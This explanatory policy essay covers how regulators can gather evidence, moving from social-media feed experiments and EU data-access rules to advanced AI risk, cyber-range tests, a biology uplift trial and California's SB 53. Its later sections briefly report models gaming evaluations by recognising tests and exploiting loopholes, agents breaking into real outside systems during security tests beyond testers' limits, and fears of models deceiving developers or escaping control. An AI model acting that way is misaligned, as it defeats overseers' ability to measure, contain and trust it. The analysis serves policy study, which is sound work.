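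Researchers who want non-public data, such as records of what an algorithm recommended to whom, apply through an online portal, explaining what they need and how they will protect it. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, checks the researchers and the project. If it approves both, it sends the platform a formal request on their behalf, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. Coimisiún na Meán handles most of these requests because most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't hold the data or if sharing them would endanger trade secrets or security.

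The common procedures and deadlines for this route took effect on 29 October 2025 through a delegated act, a regulation that fills in the details of a law. By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications under the new procedure, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, Weller said they had approved none.

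Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their rejected application in *If at first you don’t succeed*. On the day the portal opened, they applied for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Nearly four months later, the Irish regulator refused, finding that they had failed five of seven requirements. They had not proved that they worked for universities, because they had sent documents in the wrong language, and they had not sufficiently justified the data and time periods they wanted.

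Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this and accept that such sensitive data need strict safeguards. But they say a successful application takes lawyers, data protection officers and security staff, and few academics can easily get their help. Almost a year after it opened, Europe's main rule for getting evidence from platforms had produced no non-public data. That may be because the system is new, but a regulator shouldn't assume that a right to data will produce evidence in time for its next decision.

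The right is no longer limited to social media. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine and gave OpenAI four months to comply, according to *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (Mast, 2026). This could help researchers who study what chatbots tell voters a great deal, because they have had to rely partly on conversations that users donate.

Britain plans its own ban on social media for under-16s, but an expert taskforce concluded in September that researchers there still face significant barriers to the data they need (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Boutopoulou, lead author of the taskforce's report, asks who will be able to determine independently whether new protections for children work. A government should answer that question before it passes such a law.

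### Records of what companies change

Data are hard to interpret if nobody knows how the algorithm was working at the time. Meta's 63 emergency changes in 2020 altered the comparison feed partway through an experiment. Bagchi and colleagues therefore call for consistent disclosure of major changes.

A logging duty could require companies to record every ranking change that affects more than, say, 1% of users, along with the date, the reason and the results of their own tests. They would send each record to the regulator immediately and publish it a few months later, when spammers can no longer gain much from it. This would add fairly little work, because companies test such changes anyway. The Digital Services Act goes part of the way by requiring very large platforms to explain their algorithms to regulators (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

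Companies won't reliably keep such records unless they are required to. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury.

Disclosure can also fail when it is too hard to use. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the platforms' annual risk assessments and audits as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Their publication, Tech Policy Press, built an AI tool to search these documents. A log with the same few fields for every change would be much easier to use than hundreds of pages of prose.

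### Experiments without the company's consent

The X experiment shows how much researchers can do alone. Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to confirm that about 89% of the participants who ran it were using their assigned feed.

They could run the experiment only because X happened to offer both feeds. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. The requirement is meant to give users a choice, but it also gives researchers a ready-made comparison on every very large platform in the EU.

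Companies can still shut such projects down. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political adverts Facebook showed them. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts and said its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obliged it to act. An FTC official replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. A law protecting such research from account bans and lawsuits would cost the government almost nothing.

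### Introducing a rule in stages

Facebook accidentally created one of the best tests of social media's effects by opening to American colleges one after another from 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compares students at colleges that had Facebook with students at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Because whole campuses joined together, the estimate includes effects that pass between friends, which experiments on individuals miss. Facebook had no ranked feed in those years, so the study doesn't measure the effects of ranking algorithms.

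A government can do the same on purpose. In 1998, Mexico began paying poor families in 320 randomly chosen villages if their children attended school, and 186 other villages had to wait more than a year. Enrolment rose in the villages that started early, especially among girls of secondary-school age. Only the order was random, and everyone eligible eventually got the money.

Areas differ from one another, so a staged roll-out needs many of them. Suppose researchers survey 100,000 people, and 1% of the variation in their attitudes comes from differences between areas. With 1,000 people in each of 100 areas, the survey is as informative as one of about 9,100 people assigned individually, and can reliably detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations. With 250 people in each of 400 areas, it can detect an effect of about 0.03. A regulator would therefore do better to divide a country into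 many small areas than to interview more people in a few large ones. But the areas must be large enough that most friendships stay within them.

### Reporting incidents

Incident reports are most useful for harms too rare to show up in an experiment. In 1998, American regulators licensed a vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. Trials with about 10,000 vaccinated infants had not shown a significant increase in a dangerous bowel obstruction. By July 1999, a national reporting system had received 15 reports of the obstruction, and officials suspended the vaccine. Later studies estimated the risk at roughly one in 10,000, which would have meant only about one extra case in the trials.

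The 15 reports could not show how common the harm was, because nobody knew how many cases had gone unreported. Researchers used them to decide where to look, then found the answer through controlled studies. An AI regulator would need to take the same two steps.

Reports also have to be honest. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. The company's first reports to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. It was caught partly because its cars carry cameras and the crash happened on a public street. An AI company that left out an incident on its own servers would be much harder to catch.

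Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that only the EU had enacted such a duty for advanced AI. Brazil had proposed one.

### Rules that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, while a review clause only requires someone to examine it. In 1994, the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons and large magazines for ten years. In a 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department, Christopher Koper and colleagues judged that any effect on gun violence was likely to be small, and perhaps too small to measure reliably. They also warned that it was too early to tell, because the law exempted weapons and magazines people already owned. The ban lapsed that September.

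The ban ended before it could have had its full effect. A law for new social media accounts would have the same problem, since its effects would appear slowly as new users replaced old ones. Its sunset date should depend on how long the expected benefit would take to appear, rather than on the electoral calendar.

Legislators can also renew a law without learning anything, so people have good reason to fear that temporary rules will never go away. Sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the 9/11 attacks, were due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006, Congress made 14 of them permanent.

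A review works better if the law names the reviewers, funds data collection from the first day and states what result would justify renewal. Otherwise the reviewers will find, as Australia's might, that nobody took the most useful measurements before the law began.

### Cost and privacy

Evidence-seeking rules are less burdensome than bans, but they still have drawbacks. Universities pay for applications that may fail, regulators need staff who can read what they receive, and people at the end of a staged roll-out wait longer for any protection. The Digital Services Act limits the burden on smaller companies by reserving its heaviest duties for the largest services. A regulator should also identify which decision each required report could change, and drop the requirement for any report that could change none.

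Privacy is a harder problem, because stronger protection can leave researchers with less to study. In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*. The guidelines advise platforms to stop collecting data for profiling a user while that user has chosen the non-profiled feed. This protection is reasonable, but it will make it harder to work out what the ranked feed would have shown the same person. The EDPB also advises against permanently storing users' ages after an age check, so researchers evaluating an age limit may have to ask children how old they are.

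Researchers often don't need the full record. To find out whether a feed shows more hostile posts, for example, they need totals for groups of users but no names. A platform could run their code on its own computers and return only the totals, if an auditor can check that it ran the code as written.

### How the public can take part

None of these tools shows a regulator which harms matter most. In *Understanding Risk* (1996), a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that technically sound risk assessments often fail because they address questions that the people affected had not raised. It proposed alternating analysis with deliberation. The people a decision affects first help define the problem, then analysts gather evidence, and the group discusses the results and may send the analysts back with new questions.

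For feeds, the first discussion might show that people care more about a company tilting opinion towards one side than about dislike between parties. Researchers could then design the experiment to measure that tilt, rather than find out afterwards that they had measured something else.

Citizens' juries are one way to hold such discussions. In 2019, the UK's data protection regulator and health researchers convened two 18-person juries, who spent five days hearing evidence about AI decision-making. The jurors had to choose between more accurate systems and ones that could explain their decisions. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports that they preferred accuracy in healthcare, such as diagnosing strokes, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in recruitment and criminal justice.

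The jurors drew sharper distinctions than the respondents in the survey by Lima and colleagues, perhaps because they had days to think while the respondents had one line to read. Even so, 36 people can't represent a country, and the organisers chose the options. A jury is better at showing which considerations matter to people than at measuring how many people hold a view.

### Should a regulator require chronological feeds?

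Suppose a legislature is considering a law that would require the largest platforms to show every user only a chronological feed. The table scores the proposal from 0 to 5 on six questions, with higher scores favouring the law. The scores are judgements, and a reasonable person might change any of them by a point.

| Question | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is there evidence of the harm? | 2 | X's algorithm moved opinions in 2023, but experiments on Facebook found no detectable effect |
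| Is there evidence that the remedy works? | 1 | Switching X's algorithm off did not undo its effects |
| Is it cheap? | 1 | Everyone loses the ranked feed, including those who prefer it |
| Is it reversible? | 4 | Platforms can restore ranking quickly |
| Is the public concerned? | 3 | Many people worry about polarisation, but few polls ask about this remedy |
| Would the regulator learn much? | 1 | Everyone switches at once, leaving no comparison group |

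People who argue over feeds mostly argue about the first question, but the answer to the second weakens the proposal more. On X, people's chronological feeds still included the accounts they had followed under the algorithm. On Facebook in 2020, the chronological feed showed fewer uncivil posts but more content from untrustworthy sources, although Meta's emergency measures probably exaggerated the increase in untrustworthy content. Still, a law meant to protect democracy would probably have exposed people to more of this content, which is one of the things its supporters fear.

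The regulator should multiply the evidence of harm by the evidence for the remedy rather than add up the scores, because the law does good only if the feed is harmful and the law fixes it. Adding gives a total of 12 out of 30, but it lets strong public concern make up for a remedy that doesn't work. If the regulator puts the chance of serious harm at 50% and the chance that the remedy would then work at 20%, the law has a 10% chance of helping. Conclusive proof of the harm would raise that only to 20%, while conclusive proof that the remedy works on such a harm would raise it to 50%. The regulator should therefore spend its research budget on the remedy.

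Suppose the law would cost $2 billion and has a 10% chance of producing $10 billion in benefits. Its expected benefit is $1 billion, so the regulator should reject it. But a trial that reliably showed whether the law helps would be worth 0.1 × (10 − 2), or $0.8 billion, because the regulator could then adopt the law only if it worked. Even a trial with an even chance of giving a clear answer would be worth $0.4 billion, probably far more than it would cost.

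The trial should concentrate on new accounts. The X results suggest that a ranked feed affects people partly by influencing whom they follow, so a chronological feed may protect people who have never used a ranked one, even if it does little for everyone else. This is a guess, because the X users whose opinions changed had chosen the chronological feed and weren't newcomers. The regulator could have new accounts in randomly chosen areas start on a chronological feed for two years, while new accounts elsewhere start as usual. Platforms would log any ranking changes during the trial. Researchers would measure policy opinions and dislike between parties, and count untrustworthy and uncivil posts.

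A citizens' jury could meet before the trial to consider how large an increase in untrustworthy content people would accept in return for fewer uncivil posts, because experiments can estimate that trade-off but can't determine whether it is worth making. The law authorising the trial should expire after, say, three years, and state beforehand what result would justify extending the rule to all new accounts.

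Existing users don't have to wait for the trial's results to get a different feed. EU law already entitles them to a feed without profiling on the largest platforms, and the EDPB says platforms should present both options equally and not nudge people back to the profiled feed. But a feed without profiling need not be chronological, and could show everyone the most popular posts. A regulator elsewhere could require a chronological option at very little cost. This would satisfy many of the people who say they want one, and give researchers a comparison feed whatever the trial found.

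## How should regulators treat harms from advanced AI that have not happened yet?

A regulator can reasonably try out chronological feeds for two years because the worst likely result is a worse feed, which platforms can switch off. With advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them, people fear that someone might use a model to start a pandemic or shut down a power grid, or that AI systems might escape human control. Nobody can run a trial to find out whether these things would happen, so a regulator who insisted on measured harm might not act until after a disaster.

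Regulators cannot measure harms that have not happened, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as tests of what models can do, experiments on whether people can use those abilities, forecasts, and incidents that stopped short of catastrophe. In 2026 the results were alarming for cyberattacks and fairly reassuring for biology, although the biology results come from older models.

### Why platform research is a poor guide

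Researchers studied Facebook and X by comparing thousands of people who had different feeds. This method wouldn't work for a global catastrophe, which would leave no comparison group. We can also infer little from years without a catastrophe, as with any harm too rare for a study to detect.

Models also change faster than researchers can publish. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment on X in 2023 and published it in 2026. That delay is a nuisance for regulators of social media feeds, but a finding about a 2023 language model would be of little use for judging a 2026 one.

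Some mistakes are also permanent. A platform can restore an old ranking algorithm overnight, but once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, nobody can recall the copies people have made.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the regulator's problem the "evidence dilemma", because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Governments commissioned the report at a 2023 summit, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. It deliberately recommends no policies.

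The dilemma is worse for some risks than others. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for AI's ability to find software vulnerabilities. For risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers have only modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

The report soon illustrated the problem it describes. It covers research published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Two months after the report appeared, a model completed a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the first describes reliable programming and the second occasional success at hacking. Still, the second would have badly surprised a legislator who had relied on the first.

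### What capability tests show

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models' hacking ability by having them try to take over simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

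AISI cautioned that the network was easier than a real one, because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

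OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardest cyber range run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

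Twelve runs is a small sample, but it is enough to suggest a high success rate, because a model with a true rate of 75% would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3% of the time. The weaknesses are in how the test was set up. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public users, a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than planned, and nobody was defending the network. The test therefore shows what the model can do for someone who gets past its safeguards, but not how often people will get past them.

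Other tests still include problems hard enough to measure further progress. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top tier.

Passing such a test shows that a model has an ability, but failing is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better with more computing power than the test allowed. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Tests can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that answers hard questions well may be of little practical help. Bengio and colleagues call this mismatch between test results and real-world usefulness or risk the "evaluation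 gap".

### A trial in a real laboratory

Uplift studies are the most direct test of marginal risk because they measure how much AI adds to what people could already do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public uplift study on laboratory biology. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience and were given eight weeks in a real laboratory. The tasks modelled the main steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with certain safety filters off.

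Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference far from statistically significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and those with AI found it less useful as the weeks passed.

These results are somewhat reassuring, but less than the headline suggests, because so few people finished that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. A regulator who had put the chance of such a doubling at 50% should lower it only to about 40%. The same result from a study with 90% power would have justified lowering it to about 10%.

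The other results weakly suggest that AI helped. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. They were not sure that AI helped, but could probably rule out a large effect.

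The trial also tested only one route to harm. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, obstacles that AI may do little to remove. It did not test trained biologists, who may gain more from AI than novices do because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. The models were nearly a year and a half old by December 2026. The finding is good evidence that the AI of 2025 had not yet made novices dangerous, but much weaker evidence about the AI of 2027.

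### Forecasts and incidents

Before the biology trial, subject-matter experts and forecasters with strong track records predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated how many would finish and how much AI would help.

In cybersecurity, early estimates of AI progress were too low. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend too. A government planning a year ahead would have expected models to handle tasks nearly three times as long under the first estimate and almost six times as long under the second.

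Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to weigh because nobody can check them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Casper and colleagues, object that there are no past data against which to calibrate such estimates. They are right that regulators should not treat 5% like an accident rate, but ignoring the figure amounts to assuming a probability near zero.

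Incidents are the only substitute that isn't a prediction. In 2026, models from several companies got into real outside systems during security tests. AISI reported an incident from its own exercise, which ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges. These events show that an AI agent can go beyond the limits its testers intended. However, the models were told to hack something, so the incidents don't show how agents behave when they are booking travel or writing reports.

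No one can calculate a rate from these cases either, because we know about them from companies and testers that looked for them and chose to publish. Aviation regulators deal with this partly by collecting reports of near misses as well as crashes. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, which gives investigators far more cases to learn from than accidents alone would.

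### What the public wants

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said so in an AP-NORC poll (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), while 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

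Support for particular policies depends on how pollsters ask. Common Dreams reports that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules. The bill would also permanently ban "superintelligence", defined as AI that surpasses human cognition and can resist being shut down. But in a June 2026 poll, when voters had to choose between mandatory safety standards and an outright ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose the standards and 21% chose the ban, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. Voters also preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%.

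These results are compatible, because people can support a ban when a poll offers no other option and still prefer standards. Campaigners for AI regulation commissioned several of the polls, including the one in Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, which found 64% in favour of an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which was not commissioned by campaigners, similarly found that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it.

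Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* quotes a campaign statement demanding a prohibition on superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". Under that rule, the public could block superintelligence even if safety researchers were satisfied. A public veto is easier to defend here than in Happyville, because everyone would bear the risk and the experts disagree.

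Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, at the University of Zurich, suggest that a regulator who heeds the public will not necessarily take catastrophe seriously enough. In 2024 they showed 10,800 people in the US and Britain different news headlines about AI. Some people read about catastrophic risks, some about present harms such as bias and misinformation, some about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

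Whatever they had read, people thought AI was less capable of causing catastrophes than present harms, and that catastrophes were less likely. Both judgements are reasonable. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of catastrophes about the same as that of present harms. This may be partly because the scale stops at 10, so someone who gives job losses an 8 can rate human extinction at most two points higher.

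A regulator who ranked risks by these answers would put catastrophe near the bottom. Suppose one harm has a 90% chance of killing 1,000 people and another has a 1% chance of killing a million. The expected deaths are 900 and 10,000, so the unlikely harm deserves more attention, but anyone who treats the two impacts as equal will prioritize the likely one. The public's strong support for slowing AI doesn't solve this problem, because people may want a slowdown mostly to protect jobs. A government could then respond with retraining schemes and do nothing about the risk of a pandemic.

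The Zurich experiments also address the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms already happening. Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about present harms. The experiments measured the views of members of the public minutes after they read a headline. Legislators have limited time, so they could still neglect one set of harms while dealing with the other.

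### Acting on expert warnings

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) makes the strongest case for early action. He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency departments already follow this principle when they treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse. Price concludes that people who want to dismiss catastrophic AI risk carry the heavier burden of proof, since their mistake would do more harm.

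The warnings before the *Challenger* disaster are an example of what Price has in mind. Engineers at the company that supplied the shuttle's booster rockets warned of a catastrophe six months beforehand and argued against the launch the night before, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, or about one in 68, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

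One objection is that this reasoning would let anyone forbid anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price answers that the objection doesn't apply to AI because the probabilities leading AI scientists give are not tiny, which seems right. A more serious difficulty is that Price shows only that a regulator should take the risk seriously, not what to do about it. President Donald Trump opposes slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. If he is right that others would build the same systems, an American pause would prevent little harm even if the danger is real.

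### Waiting for demonstrated marginal risk

Supporters of waiting can point to the biology trial, which found no improvement in novices' success even though experts had forecast that AI would more than double it. A government that had restricted models because of the forecast would have burdened researchers and students to prevent something that, as far as anyone can tell, was not yet happening. Rules written before anyone has seen a harm may also target the wrong thing. Members of Congress made this argument against a California bill in 2024. In a letter quoted by Casper and colleagues, they wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties.

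The cyber results are the best argument against waiting until a danger has been demonstrated. Two models beat AISI's hardest network eight months after a model first beat its small, weakly defended one. The European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law, and even a fairly modest Californian law took almost a year from introduction to taking effect. A government that waits for a demonstration before it starts to legislate will therefore usually finish several generations of models later.

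Scientists have sometimes persuaded governments to act before a harm was detected. According to a history of ozone research quoted by Casper and colleagues, scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to check. Waiting for demonstrated risk is more defensible if someone is looking for it and a rule is ready for what they may find.

### Building resilience

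A government can also prepare society to withstand attacks and accidents, whoever or whatever causes them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They doubt that a government can stay safe by controlling models alone, because they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They also think AI's effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by the technology. This idea builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

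Resilience is especially useful under the evidence dilemma because it helps even if the forecasts are wrong. A hospital that installs security updates promptly and keeps offline backups is safer from human criminals as well as from AI. Disease surveillance and vaccine factories also help against natural pandemics. A regulator can support such measures without first settling how likely an AI catastrophe is.

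But if hospitals take years to adopt AI because of old equipment and tight budgets, they will probably also take years to fix their security, and attackers don't have to wait for them. Some harms may also be too large to absorb, and a society that has lost control of its AI systems may not be able to recover. Bengio and colleagues treat resilience as one of several layers of defence, needed because the others will sometimes fail, which seems right.

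These positions overlap more than their supporters' rhetoric suggests. Kapoor and colleagues want to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, to get early warning. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers AI agents produced. People who fear rapid self-improvement and people who doubt it could both learn from repeating those tests.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

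A capability threshold lets a regulator decide now how to respond to a danger that may appear later. The regulator or company names a dangerous ability, chooses a test for it, and commits to particular safeguards if the test shows that a model has it. This is a more specific version of the blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues called for in 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025. OpenAI, for example, rated GPT-6.2 Astra at its "Critical" level for cyber ability, and AISI said its results supported the rating.

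Safeguards take time to build, so the trigger for them has to come well before the danger. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 100 hours, and safeguards take six months to prepare. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every eight months, the trigger should be set at about 59 hours. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the figure drops to about 41 hours. A regulator who isn't sure of the pace should choose the lower figure.

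A capability threshold gives early warning only if models improve gradually. On AISI's hardest range, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all the runs it finished. A threshold of 20% success, for example, would have given no warning, because no model AISI tested scored between zero and 100%. Regulators therefore need tests of several difficulties, including some well below the level that worries them, and need to replace tests as models master them.

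Many laws use computing power, rather than test results, as the trigger for regulation. A developer knows how much computing power it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, since a small specialised model could be riskier than a large general one. A sensible arrangement is to use computing power to decide which developers must run tests, and the test results to decide which must add safeguards.

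### California's two attempts

California's legislature has passed two bills aimed at AI catastrophes that had not yet happened. It passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. He signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
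| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of such harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

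SB 1047 and SB 53 both define harms that nobody had observed, but they differ in what they require of developers. SB 1047 would have required a developer to judge whether an unprecedented disaster was unreasonably likely, and would have let the state sue if the developer got it wrong. SB 53 mainly requires a developer to explain how it makes that judgement. It is therefore mostly a process rule, in the sense used by Casper and colleagues, which makes it easier to justify on limited evidence.

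In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be as dangerous, and he called for rules based on empirical evidence. SB 53 nevertheless kept the same computing threshold. It also requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, which partly addresses his concern.

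SB 53 gives companies' own capability thresholds some legal force. A large developer must publish its plan for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and California can fine it up to $1 million for breaking that plan. But the developer writes the plan, so a company that sets its thresholds very high can comply without doing much. The fine is also small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

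The law's definition of an incident is also too narrow. It mostly covers events that cause death or injury, plus cases where a model deceives its developer in ways that show a greater catastrophic risk. A model that broke into an outside company's network during a test and hurt nobody might not count. The definition should include near misses like this, because they are among the best evidence available about harms that have never happened.

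### Federal, European and British action

The US had no comparable federal law in December 2026. Joe Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which put laws like SB 53 at risk. The Sanders-Casar bill has not passed, so the federal government relies mostly on companies' voluntary commitments.

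The EU has the most demanding rules. Its AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Here, unlike in the Digital Services Act, the term means a risk of large-scale harm from the model itself. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act lets the European Commission fine them from August 2026.

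A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Developers that sign it must define risk levels by what a model can do, include at least one level their model has not yet reached, and estimate when they will reach it. Even wrong estimates could be useful, because the Commission would learn how far to trust later ones. Developers that don't sign must show their compliance in some other way.

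Britain has relied on testing rather than legislation, and AISI can examine new models only because companies let it. According to Constantin, its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days in mid-November 2026. OpenAI launched the model within days, with its safeguards on, and AISI published its results on 1 December. The government's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the design of the range, then told organisations to reassess their defences. Organisations would have had more time to do this if AISI had published its results before the launch, but no British law required OpenAI to wait.
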